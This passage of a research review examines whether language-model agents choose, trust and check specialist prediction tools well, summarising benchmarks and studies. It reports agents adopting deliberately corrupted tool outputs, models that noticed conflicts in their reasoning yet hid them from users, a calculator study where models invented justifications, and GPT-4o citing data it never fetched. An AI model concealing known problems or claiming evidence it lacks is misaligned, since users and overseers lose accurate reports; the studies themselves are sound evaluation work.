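Bao and colleagues used a different check to stop leaked columns. They recorded when each column becomes available, and their program removed any that became available after the prediction date. It treated a calculated column as available only once all its sources were. The program caught the leak in all ten runs, even after the researchers renamed the columns to sound harmless. A filter that looked for suspicious names caught all ten with the original names and none with the new ones. The program depends on correct records, so someone who knows the business has to specify when staff fill in each column. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) takes a related approach, giving code-writing agents a set of commands that reject certain leaks when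 a program calls them.

### Replacing the router with a trained classifier

Choosing from a fixed list of tools is a prediction problem, so a small specialist model can do it. *TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an agent that uses email, music and shopping apps. Before acting, the agent had GPT-5.4 read about 21,000 tokens and shortlist the tools it might need.

The researchers turned 605 successful runs into a table. Each row paired a moment in a run with one candidate tool. The columns included the agent's latest written reasoning, the step number and which tools tend to appear together. The label recorded whether the run used the tool. They trained CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, to rank the tools. Depending on the app, its top nine included 92 to 100 per cent of the tools that successful runs had used. Each shortlist took 2.7 milliseconds instead of 7.5 seconds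 and cost a tiny fraction of a cent instead of about five cents.

In a live test on 24 tasks, the agent succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time with the classifier and 29.2 per cent with GPT-5.4. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from the classifier being 18.8 points worse to 16.7 points better, so the test is too small to rule out a substantial loss.

TabAgent did less well at a task closer to choosing between TabPFN and Chronos, which was picking the best of 12 language models for each question. It scored 71 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for always using the single best model and 94 per cent for a perfect choice every time. GPT-5.4, given a few examples, scored 50 per cent.

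The classifier learns from successful runs, and about 118 of them were enough to reach 90 per cent of its full shortlisting quality. It cannot handle a new domain without more data, and it reproduces the habits of the agent it copies. When its confidence is low, software can send the decision back to the language model. Even with a perfect shortlist, the language model would still have to choose the target column and the data.

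### Testing whether selection improves with capability

The existing results are mixed. Newer GPT and DeepSeek models are better at using required tools but make more calls that the benchmark counts as unnecessary. GPT-6 Astra follows an instruction about dates that older models often broke, but without the instruction it still uses leaked columns. Many comparisons change both the model and the interface, and changing the interface alone can greatly change the error rate.

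A better experiment would give several generations of one model family the same interface and the same prediction tasks. The tools would include a tabular model, a forecaster and some irrelevant programs. Researchers would measure the average error L of every option on each kind of task, including the option of answering alone, and then calculate

cost of choosing badly = L(model's choice) − min over options of L(option)

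They would need to measure L for each language model when it answers without tools. Otherwise, a stronger model that rightly answered more questions itself would appear to underuse its tools.

Researchers should also score the four decisions separately. To test the choice of arguments, they could specify the right specialist model and data, then include a second yes/no column that the language model might confuse with the target. To test the choice of data, they could add a column recorded after the outcome, give it an uninformative name, and note in the documentation when staff fill it in. If bad choices harmed predictions less with each generation of language models, selection would be improving with capability. The experiment should compare the language model with a fixed rule, such as "always send tables to TabPFN and time series to Chronos", because a language model that cannot beat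 that rule adds nothing to the choice of specialist.

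## Does the language model judge the answer it gets back?

When the phone company's specialist model returns `row 5: yes 0.65, no 0.35`, the language model still has to decide whether to pass the prediction on, adjust it for something the specialist did not receive, check it against another source, or warn the employee that it may be unreliable. If the language model only ever passes predictions on, it will repeat every mistake the specialist makes.

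### How specialist models fail

Tabular foundation models lead the rankings on average, but they do worse than older methods on some datasets. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight of them in a study of how many layers a developer could remove. On two large sets of intensive-care records, even the full version of TabPFN-3 had a lower AUC than XGBoost.

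| Dataset | Rows | TabPFN-3 | Tuned XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | 26,538 | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 30,000 | 0.759 | 0.792 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease | 270 | 0.901 | 0.885 |

The researchers gave TabPFN-3 at most 3,000 labelled rows, although the two hospital training sets had about 18,000 and 20,000. On the small datasets, where it could use every labelled row, it came out slightly ahead, though scores varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between random splits. The hospital results therefore probably understate what TabPFN-3 can do. A phone company could impose the same limit by accident, for instance by using a server that accepts only a few thousand rows, and the probabilities would look the same as usual.

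Specialist models also lose accuracy when the new rows differ from the labelled ones. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models on three public datasets with such differences. In one, the labelled rows described Americans outside the South, and the models had to predict who had voted in the South. In another, the labelled and new rows described children from households with different poverty levels. AUC typically fell by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest drops on the poverty dataset. Loza and colleagues write that every model got worse, but their breakdown includes a few small improvements.

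A specialist's probabilities can be wrong too. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, tested TabPFN v2 on artificial data with known true probabilities. The points in each dataset formed a shape, such as a distorted circle, and the researchers added noise, distortion and irrelevant columns to create nine levels of difficulty. TabPFN's confidence in its answer differed from the true probability by an average of 0.022 on the three easiest levels and 0.244 on the three hardest. If the larger gap came from overconfidence, a stated probability of 0.90 would correspond to a true probability of about 0.66.

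Hu and Ghelichi also found a warning sign inside the model. At each layer, they linked every row's vector to its four nearest neighbours, then counted the separate groups that formed and dissolved from layer to layer. This count had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the error in the probabilities. Both the count and the error rise with the difficulty setting, so the correlation looks stronger than it would be on ordinary data. An orchestrator could not use this warning sign, because a normal tool call returns only the prediction.

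### Errors without an error message

None of the failures above produces an error message. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) pointed out that such silent failures become more common when the tool is a trained model, such as an object detector that mistakes a tomato for an apple. In their main test, five language models answered arithmetic problems using a broken calculator. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it.

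A one-sentence warning that the tool could be wrong helped most models. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the warning raised its accuracy from 46 to 81 per cent. GPT-4 improved only from 86 to 89 per cent. Adding a confidence score for the calculator's output also helped most models, but Sun and colleagues computed that score from how far the wrong result was from the right one, which a real tool could not do.

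Results on longer tasks are less encouraging. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and made one tool call fail in each run. The models treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3 per cent of the time, but a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent, 58.8 per cent of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of cases where the call had worked, so some of the wrong values they seemed to detect were probably false alarms.

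Kraishan then told two of the models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection rate for wrong values barely changed, from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent. A similar warning had helped in the calculator test, perhaps because the model there had only one result to judge, while these agents had to notice the error in the middle of a plan, though the models and the wording also differed.

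A bad prediction is harder to catch than either kind of error. The language model can catch a wrong value if it contradicts something else in the task, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. It has no such check for a predicted 0.65 chance that a customer will cancel, and that prediction isn't wrong just because the customer stays. The score is accurate if 65 of every 100 customers who receive it cancel. Checking this requires the outcomes of many customers, which the language model seldom has.

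### A graph network offered as a tool

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, tested how an agent treats a real predictive model. They used a graph of 169,000 research papers linked by citations, in which the task is to assign each paper to one of 40 subjects. They trained a graph neural network on papers with known subjects, froze its weights and compared four arrangements:

- an agent that read the start of the paper's title and abstract and could call the network
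- an agent that read the same text and could look up as many as ten linked papers, with their subjects where known
- the network alone
- the language model alone, with only the text

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest language model in the test, with the test papers grouped by how many of their linked papers share their subject. The last column shows the accuracy of a perfect chooser, which counts a paper as correct if either agent, or the language model alone, got it right.

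| Linked papers on the same subject | Agent with network | Agent with lookup | Network alone | Language model alone | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 70% or more | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

The agent with the network gave the same answer as the network for 97.6 to 99.2 per cent of papers, depending on the group. It gave the same answer as it had without any tool for only 17 to 37 per cent. Besides a predicted subject, the agent could request link probabilities and a score described as higher when the network was more likely to be wrong. It could make up to six calls per paper, but made exactly one for 83 per cent of papers.

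Wang and Vemuri measured the cost of this copying with the oracle gap, which is the perfect chooser's accuracy minus the agent's. For papers whose neighbours mostly share their subject, the gap is

0.93 − 0.71 = 0.22

For 22 of every 100 such papers, the agent was wrong while the lookup agent or the language model alone was right. Using lookup for every paper would recover 10 of those 22 points, because lookup scored 0.81. Recovering the other 12 would require choosing correctly for each paper. The perfect chooser must know the answer before it chooses, so its score is an upper limit that a real system is unlikely to reach.

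The researchers then tried to close some of the gap with a gate, a rule outside the language model that selects which source to use. The gate used lookup when the known labels of a paper's neighbours agreed closely enough, and the network otherwise.

| Linked papers on the same subject | Agent with network | With the gate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 0.29 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.44 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
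| 70% or more | 0.71 | 0.83 | +0.12 |

The three changes add up to −0.02 and the groups were the same size, so average accuracy fell slightly, from 0.481 to 0.475. The gate could measure whether the neighbours agreed with one another, but not whether the paper itself belonged with them. The same gate might raise average accuracy in a graph where most papers resemble their neighbours.

More elaborate gates used four signals, including the network's confidence and the number of links. The best reached 0.537, compared with 0.656 for the perfect chooser. It recovered about a third of the available improvement ((0.537 − 0.481) / (0.656 − 0.481)), and a less flexible version recovered about a sixth.

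A second graph, of Wikipedia articles on computer science, gave similar results. The agent agreed with the network for 96 to 100 per cent of articles, and the oracle gap was again positive in every group. This time the gap was largest for articles that differed from their neighbours, where lookup scored 0.38 and the agent 0.25.

The experiment has several limits. The largest model tested has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Each figure in the first table comes from five runs of 50 papers. The prompt included an instruction to consult tools before answering, which partly explains why the agents made the single call, but not why they then copied the result. Near-total copying may also be particular to Qwen, because two other 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and OLMo-2, agreed with the network on only 53 and 60 per cent of papers.

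### When copying makes sense

Wang and Vemuri's results show that copying the network's answer was mostly the right policy, even though they describe the agent as a parrot. The network was more accurate than the language model's own reading in all three groups. Mistral and OLMo-2, which departed from the network's answer more often, scored 0.32 and 0.36 on a sample where the network scored 0.49.

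According to the paper's appendix, the agent with the network did not have the lookup tool, which belonged to a separate agent. The paper still states that the agent left better alternatives unused, including lookup. The gap of 0.22 shows what a system with both tools might gain, rather than what an agent lost by ignoring a tool it had.

An agent should replace the specialist's answer only if

P(own answer is right | e) > P(specialist is right | e)

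where e is all the evidence available to the agent. If the specialist is usually better and nothing in e distinguishes its mistakes from its successes, the right-hand side is larger every time. A perfectly sensible agent would then copy every answer, and its agreement rate would be 100 per cent. A high agreement rate therefore cannot show by itself whether an agent has exercised judgement. The weak results of the trained gates suggest that e contained little useful evidence in this case. The agent did neglect the score that might have flagged errors, but the gates did not use that score either, so it is unclear how much it would have helped.

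Judgement is more valuable when the orchestrator has evidence that the specialist lacks. Suppose a support agent has noted that the phone company's fifth customer is moving abroad, and that such notes are six times as common among customers who leave as among otherwise similar customers who stay. The odds of cancelling are then

(0.65 / 0.35) × 6 ≈ 11.1

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.92. A good orchestrator would neither copy 0.65 nor reject it, but use it as a starting point. None of the experiments in this area tests that kind of adjustment.

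### Deliberately corrupted answers

Other experiments measure over-reliance more directly by giving agents answers known to be wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with three tools: a web search for factual questions, another language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code for arithmetic. The researchers altered each tool's output to include a plausible wrong answer.

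The adoption rate is how often an agent puts that wrong answer into its final reply. The override rate is the same rate, counting only questions the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The override rate better measures misplaced trust, because an agent that cannot answer a question itself has good reason to rely on the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
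|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could, for example, correctly name the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II when given altered search results. The adoption rate fell to 12.6 per cent when the search results gave an absurd answer taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

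Agents often noted problems with a tool's result in their reasoning but left them out of their replies. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong result from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned some conflict or problem with the output in at least 88 per cent of cases and the correct value in 64 to 73 per cent. Across all the models, only 4.2 per cent of replies that used a wrong search or code result included a warning to the user. Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote most of those warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5 per cent.

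Yang and colleagues also tested four leading models on 90 of the search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 49 to 59 per cent of the time and had override rates of 33 to 40 per cent. Each model answered each question once with the altered results, so these estimates are rough. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95 per cent interval for the override rate runs from 14 to 55 per cent.

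None of these tools is a predictive model like TabPFN. The override rate has no exact equivalent for predictions, because a model that guesses correctly about one customer may have been lucky. The researchers also made every relevant result wrong, whereas a good specialist model is right most of the time.

One of the follow-up tests more closely resembles passing a table by reference. Seven language models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the tool had read. When the tool's report was wrong, they adopted its answer 94.7 per cent of the time. Similarly, an orchestrator that never receives the customer table has almost nothing to check the prediction against.

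Another follow-up shows how errors can spread through a chain of tools. In 54 tasks, six models had to find a fact with one tool and then use it in a calculation with another. They were right more than 98 per cent of the time when both tools returned correct results, but only 20 to 26 per cent of the time when both returned wrong ones. A phone company would run a similar risk if an agent used a Chronos forecast to calculate next year's revenue.

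### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Yang and colleagues tried three added instructions on six models. Each cell in the table gives the figures for search, document summaries and code, in that order.

| Instruction | Wrong answers adopted | Accuracy when the tool was right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, 39%, 40% | 94%, 68%, 100% |
| Compare results with your own knowledge | 68%, 29%, 31% | 91%, 64%, 100% |
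| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70%, 35%, 30% | 94%, 70%, 100% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72%, 38%, 39% | 93%, 66%, 100% |

Telling models to rely on their own knowledge also made them reject some correct answers. Asking them to verify conflicts had a smaller effect on two of the tools but did not reduce accuracy. For a prediction, verifying could mean calling a second tabular model, or hiding some known outcomes and testing the first model on them. Verifying would help less if both models failed for the same reason, for example because all the labelled customers came from another region.

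When the researchers labelled altered search results as having low reliability and told the models to consider the label, adoption fell modestly, from 75.4 to 70.3 per cent. With a high-reliability label, it was 74.9 per cent. A specialist's server could supply more specific information, such as the AUC on held-out customers and the period and region the labelled rows cover, but the experiment does not show whether language models would use it well.

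Further training helped little. The most successful method rewarded models for preferring replies that resisted the wrong answer. It cut adoption of wrong answers by at most 4.7 percentage points and slightly reduced accuracy when the returned answer was correct. Training on examples of good behaviour did not reliably lower adoption, and it reduced accuracy with correct answers in all three models.

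The researchers also looked at the models' internal vectors after the code tool returned a result. A simple classifier could use these vectors to tell correct results from altered ones almost perfectly, but this information often did not change the model's final answer. Adjusting the vectors directly reduced adoption, but it clearly improved accuracy in only one of three models. A model can recompute a sum, but an equally clear internal sign seems less likely for a prediction about a customer whose outcome nobody knows.

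### Do stronger models judge better?

The evidence on whether larger language models judge answers better appears to conflict. In Wang and Vemuri's experiment, Qwen2.5 agreed with the graph network 60 per cent of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 97 per cent at 3 billion and 98 per cent at 7 billion. For papers that resemble their neighbours, the oracle gap grew from 0.12 at 3 billion to 0.22 at 7 billion, mainly because the 7-billion model did better with lookup. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer wrong answers. GPT-5.4 mini adopted 72 per cent of the altered search answers, compared with 83 per cent for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. With code, however, the larger of two open GPT models did slightly worse than the smaller one.

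Wang and Vemuri measured agreement with a network that was usually better than the language model, so copying it more closely was an improvement. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.12 to 0.28 below the network because it so often departed from the network's answers. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with answers that were always wrong. A more capable model could therefore agree more often in the first study and less often in the second, because it would use a good tool more consistently and reject more bad results.

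A third experiment, in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), tested whether models can work out the best level of trust when they have all the facts. It used 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner, such as an adviser on shipping routes. The prompt states how the partner behaves and what each option costs. The model makes three decisions in turn, such as whether to rely on the partner, test it, help it or do without it. Because the rules are explicit, the researchers could calculate the option with the lowest expected cost at every step.

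GPT-5.6 Sol chose that option 99.0 per cent of the time, and the other six models chose it between 80.9 and 93.2 per cent of the time. A common mistake was paying for checks that cost more than they were expected to save.

In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Across 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of the unnecessary tests could not have changed any later decision. If the phone company gives a discount to everyone above 0.50, for example, a second opinion that might move the fifth customer's probability from 0.65 to 0.60 would not change whether that customer gets one.

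In some scenarios, Chu and Huang gave models the correct probability of each state the partner could be in, but that did not reliably fix these mistakes. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that a language model can reason almost perfectly about trust when it is told how reliable its partner is. But the scenarios involved no real tools, and an orchestrator with a prediction from TabPFN usually has to discover that reliability itself. The three experiments are therefore compatible, since some current models can apply the rule for trusting a source, but models may still fail to notice that a particular result deserves less trust.

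Extra reasoning does not clearly help a model notice when a tool call has gone wrong. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible wrong answers with all three tools. But Kraishan found that reasoning versions reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning versions changed their next action 10.4 points more often but completed tasks no more reliably. Yang and colleagues measured the final answer, while Kraishan's measure of reporting covers what the agent writes just after the failure, so a model could do well on the first and badly on the second.

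### Confidence after using a tool

An orchestrator that cannot identify a bad answer could still tell the user how far to trust the answer, but only if its stated confidence is lower when the answer is wrong. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for its confidence with and without tools. They compared three set-ups using questions the model got wrong in all three, so its confidence should ideally have been close to zero.

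| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ), web search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Several facts combined (HotpotQA), web search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500), code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. The researchers suggest this is because search returns noisy text that seems to support an answer, while code gives definite feedback. Even with code, the model was still about 89 per cent confident in its wrong answers, so the improvement was small compared with the overconfidence that remained.

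A specialist predictive model does not fit either category neatly. A prediction of 0.65 does not verify anything, even though it looks as definite as a program's output. The orchestrator should therefore report the specialist's probability and the evidence for its accuracy, rather than make up its own confidence figure.

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents to report better confidence. One of their rewards was

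R = c − λ(q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence loses 0.81 points, but one given with 0.3 confidence loses only 0.09. A correct answer given with no confidence scores 0, the same as a wrong answer given with no confidence, so the researchers also designed a reward in which every correct answer scores more than every wrong one. Across their three models, training of this kind reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 68 per cent, while accuracy stayed competitive. They tested it on search and mathematics, where each question has one right answer. For a specialist's predictions, the training would have to score probabilities against the outcomes of many customers.

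### Testing judgement on real predictions

A better experiment would test several generations of language models with a current specialist such as TabPFN, on private tables with known outcomes. Each language model should be able to call the specialist, use a simple alternative such as looking up similar customers, or read a few rows itself. The prompt should not tell it to use any of these.

Researchers could then vary whether the agent has reason to doubt the specialist. In one condition, the specialist would do badly because all the labelled customers came from one region, and the documentation would mention the region. In a second, it would do equally badly, but nothing would reveal the problem. In a third, it would work well, but the documentation would contain a warning that did not apply to the table. An agent with good judgement would change its answer only in the first condition,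 while a merely cautious agent would also change it in the third.

The score should compare the agent with the best rule that researchers can train on the same information, rather than with a perfect chooser:

judgement = (A_agent − A_copy) / (A_rule − A_copy)

Here A_copy is the accuracy of always repeating the specialist's answer, and A_rule is the accuracy of the trained rule. The measure makes sense only where the rule beats copying. An agent scores 0 if it is as accurate as copying, 1 if it is as accurate as the rule, and less than 0 if its interventions make it less accurate than copying. For probabilities, researchers could replace accuracy with the reduction in squared error. An agent would then get credit for raising a probability from 0.65 to 0.92 after reading the note about the customer who is moving abroad.

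## Do the combined systems predict better?

A combined system can make some bad calls and still predict better than a language model alone, if the specialist's good predictions outweigh them. Checking whether it does requires an end-to-end test, which scores the final answer rather than any one step. Li and colleagues built one called EywaBench for their system Eywa, which pairs a language model with Chronos or TabPFN.

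### How EywaBench scores an answer

EywaBench has 200 tasks from nine fields, such as energy, drug research and business. In 82 tasks the system has to continue a time series, and in 40 it has to fill in missing values in a table. The other 78 are science questions in ordinary language, which neither specialist model helps much with. Each answer gets a utility score between 0 and 1, and the overall result is the average over all tasks.

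For a forecast, the score combines two measures of relative error. If y is the true value and ŷ the forecast, then, apart from safeguards for values near zero,

sMAPE = average of 2|y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

MAAPE = average of arctan(|y − ŷ| / |y|)

utility = 1 − ½ × (sMAPE / 2 + MAAPE / (π/2))

Suppose the phone company loses 800 customers in a month. A forecast of 880 scores 0.94, and a forecast of 1,200, which is 50 per cent too high, still scores 0.75. Small differences in utility can therefore correspond to large differences in error. Halving the error from 20 to 10 per cent raises the score only from 0.89 to 0.94.

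The score also depends on how close the values are to zero. A forecast of 0.2 for a true value of 0.1 scores 0.58, while a forecast of 1.2 for a true value of 1.1 scores 0.95, although both miss by 0.1. Li and colleagues rescaled some series, including the NASDAQ index, and rescaling can move values close to zero.

Table tasks are scored by the share of correct labels, or by the forecast formula if the target is a number. A language answer scores 1 for an exact match. A wrong number scores less as its relative error grows, and any other answer can score up to 0.8 for words and characters it shares with the reference. An average utility of 0.66 does not therefore mean the system got 66 per cent of the tasks right.

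### What the specialists added

All the systems below ran on GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025.

| System | Specialists | Utility | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language model | none | 0.615 | 4,469 | 25 |
| EywaAgent (one language model) | assigned by experts | 0.656 | 3,137 | 23 |
| Team that debates | none | 0.646 | 13,216 | 78 |
| EywaMAS (team that debates) | assigned by experts | 0.676 | 11,214 | 72 |
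| EywaOrchestra | chosen by a planner | 0.675 | 8,335 | 48 |

Adding a specialist raised utility by 0.040 for a single language model and by 0.030 for a debating team, and reduced token use in both cases. The comparisons are fair in one respect, because each pair uses the same language model and way of working. If scores on the 78 language questions did not change, the single model's average gain on the other 122 tasks was 0.040 × 200/122, or about 0.066.

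Debate alone raised the score by 0.031, three-quarters of the gain from adding the specialist to a single model, but the debating team used more than four times as many tokens as EywaAgent. Other ways of using tokens on language models scored lower. Having a model refine its own answer scored 0.629, and two methods that combine different language models scored 0.627 and 0.619.

The results by field fit this explanation less well. If the specialist models caused the gain, it should be larger in fields with a larger share of forecasts and tables. Yet the smallest gain was in energy (0.019), where 20 of the 25 tasks involve structured data, and the largest was in space science (0.089), where only 7 of 15 do. Energy had less room to improve, because the language model alone scored 0.82 there. With 15 to 28 tasks per field, chance could also explain much of the pattern, and the main results table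 gives no margins of error.

EywaOrchestra's planner scored within 0.0015 of the team configured by experts, a difference of less than a third of one task's maximum score. This is limited evidence for automatic selection, because the choice of specialist was easy. The planner's prompt includes the type of each task, and the only specialists were one forecaster and one tabular model. Choosing among several tabular models would be a harder test. EywaOrchestra also used 2.7 times as many tokens as EywaAgent to gain 0.019 in utility.

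### What EywaBench leaves out

Li and colleagues compared Eywa with single language models and with teams of them, none of which could run code. A language model with a Python interpreter could have fitted boosted trees to the tables or a standard statistical forecaster to the series, so part of the 0.040 gain may come from doing any proper calculation at all.

The comparison also doesn't test the specialist models on their own. They cannot process a written request, but each EywaBench task is labeled by type and specifies how many values to return. A short script could use this information to send every series to Chronos and every table to TabPFN. If the script matched EywaAgent on those 122 tasks, the language model would be adding convenience rather than accuracy.

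Li and colleagues did vary the language model:

| Language model | EywaAgent | EywaMAS | EywaOrchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.568 | 0.624 | 0.621 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.656 | 0.676 | 0.675 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.664 | – | – |

The paper's appendix states that all three versions running on GPT-4.1 nano beat GPT-5 nano working alone, but the paper's own figures show that only two did. GPT-5 nano alone scored 0.615, while EywaAgent with GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.568. The other two versions beat GPT-5 nano by less than 0.01.

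They also attribute Eywa's gains mainly to combining different kinds of model rather than to a particular language model. But moving EywaAgent from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5 nano raised its score by 0.088, more than twice as much as adding a specialist to GPT-5 nano did.

Some of that 0.088 must come from the language questions, but probably not all of it. In business, for example, the upgrade raised EywaAgent's score from 0.556 to 0.737, and only 8 of the 22 tasks are language questions. Those eight would have had to improve by an average of 0.50 each to account for the whole rise. GPT-4.1 nano probably mishandled some of the forecasts and tables too, even though it had the same specialists available.

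The next step up, to GPT-5 mini, added only 0.008. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the specialists now limit the score. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5 mini without a specialist, so it can't show whether the specialist's advantage was shrinking. Xu and colleagues point out that a stronger language model may not need a tool that a weaker one relies on. GPT-5 nano was small even when it was new, and much stronger models are now available.

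### Forecasting agents on public leaderboards

Chen and colleagues describe agents as competitive on forecasting leaderboards, citing the 2024 paper that introduced GIFT-Eval. That paper is older than most of the agents in their survey. GIFT-Eval covers 144,000 time series from 23 datasets and supplies training data that do not overlap with the test data. Chen and colleagues also caution that the agents' tasks and test conditions vary too much to compare all the agents fairly.

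A leaderboard can show which system is most accurate, but it gives only the error of each system as a whole. Xu and colleagues list Timer-S1, a specialist model with 8.3 billion parameters and no language model, as the state of the art on GIFT-Eval. An agent that ran Timer-S1 and passed on its forecast unchanged would get the same score, even though its language model had contributed nothing to the forecast.

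An agent could beat every specialist it calls just by averaging their forecasts, without any useful reasoning. If two unbiased forecasts have equally large and unrelated errors, averaging them reduces the typical error by 29 per cent. Combined forecasts did well in M4, a large forecasting competition, long before anyone built agents of this kind. An agent that consults Chronos and two other forecasters should therefore be compared with a plain average of the same three forecasts.

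Cost is another gap in the evidence. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, in which none of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of running them. Some also left out details of the software around the language model. Because of these omissions, Xu and colleagues did not rank systems across papers. Their example is FLAIRR-TS, an agent that lowered its forecasting error by repeatedly refining its prompt. Each refinement requires more model calls, and nobody has established whether the improvement is worth the expense.

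How these agents divide the work suggests where a language model itself could improve predictions. CastFlow uses language models to plan and to reflect on results, but a dedicated forecaster produces the numbers. EventCast, which predicts online shopping demand, takes planned events from a company database and summarises them for a demand model. Past demand figures do not contain those events, so the summaries add information. Xu and colleagues class the evidence for EventCast as a case study, so it is still unclear how often this helps.

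### A greenhouse with and without predictive models

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, tested the same idea on a physical system. They gave GPT-4o control of a small greenhouse, an acrylic box about half a metre wide with a live plant inside. GPT-4o had to keep the air at a target temperature by setting a heater's power and switching a fan on or off. It worked in one of three ways:

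- from the prompt alone, which gave the current, target and outside temperatures
- with a database of earlier runs
- with a predictive model, which estimated the temperature that would follow from any proposed setting

The predictive model was a linear model, an LSTM neural network, or a hybrid that used a neural network to correct a physics equation. The LSTM and the hybrid predicted temperatures much more accurately than the linear model.

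GPT-4o kept reasonably close to the target in every version. Its average error was lowest with the database and with the LSTM, followed closely by the prompt-only version when the instructions also asked it to limit fan use. The hybrid and the linear model both fell in the middle of the range, although the hybrid was a much better predictor. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that adding tools changed the style of control but did not reliably make it more accurate.

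One of their examples suggests why. The box was at 27°C, the target was 30°C, and GPT-4o was to use the fan as little as possible. It asked the LSTM about four heater settings with the fan off:

| Heater power | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26.80°C |
| 50% | 28.43°C |
| 80% | 28.93°C |
| 100% | 30.08°C |

The LSTM predicted that full power would bring the box within a tenth of a degree of the 30°C target, and that 80 per cent would leave it more than a degree too cold. GPT-4o nevertheless chose 80 per cent, giving the reason that full power could overshoot. Rasheed and colleagues present this as a success, but the summarised log wrongly lists 80 per cent as the setting closest to the target.

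A simple loop would have done better, without a language model. The heater has 21 power levels and the fan has two states, so the loop could have sent all 42 combinations to the LSTM and picked the one whose prediction was closest to the target. Model predictive control is a more elaborate version of this method, and Rasheed and colleagues compare it with GPT-4o in a separate paper.

In another example, GPT-4o stopped before fetching any temperatures from the database, but still cited "historical data" for its decision. It also turned on the fan, which draws in air at 22.6°C, when it was supposed to heat the box from 28.4°C to 31°C.

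Predictive models did make a clear difference when the instructions changed. When asked to limit fan use, the versions with predictive models cut it the most, but they then strayed further from the target whenever the box had to cool down. The prompt-only version hardly changed because it had already used the fan little. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would be less likely to misread a list of four temperatures. The test used one small box with a growing plant, so small differences between versions may also be due to chance.

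### Systems in medicine, biology and chemistry

The best-known combined systems in science report larger gains, but they seldom include the comparison that would show where the gain came from.

Ferber and colleagues (2025, *Nature Cancer*) built an oncology agent around GPT-4. The agent could call image models that detect genetic changes in tumours from microscope slides, and search medical databases and guidelines. On 20 realistic patient cases, its decision-making accuracy was 87.2 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

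The difference is very large, but GPT-4 alone had neither the image models nor the documents. If the right treatment depends on a mutation that can only be detected from the slide, a system without the slide's result has to guess. The comparison therefore shows that the missing information mattered, but not how much the agent's choice of tools added. Measuring that would require a test in which a fixed program collects the output of every relevant tool and gives it to GPT-4. If GPT-4 also reached 87 per cent that way, the improvement would be due to the image models and the documents.

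The Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues (2025) described in *Nature*, gave language-model agents a more open-ended job. With limited human guidance, the agents planned how to redesign nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. They chose and combined three existing programs. ESM suggested mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each altered nanobody would fit the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly the two would bind. The procedure produced 92 designs, and laboratory tests found two with improved binding to recent variants.

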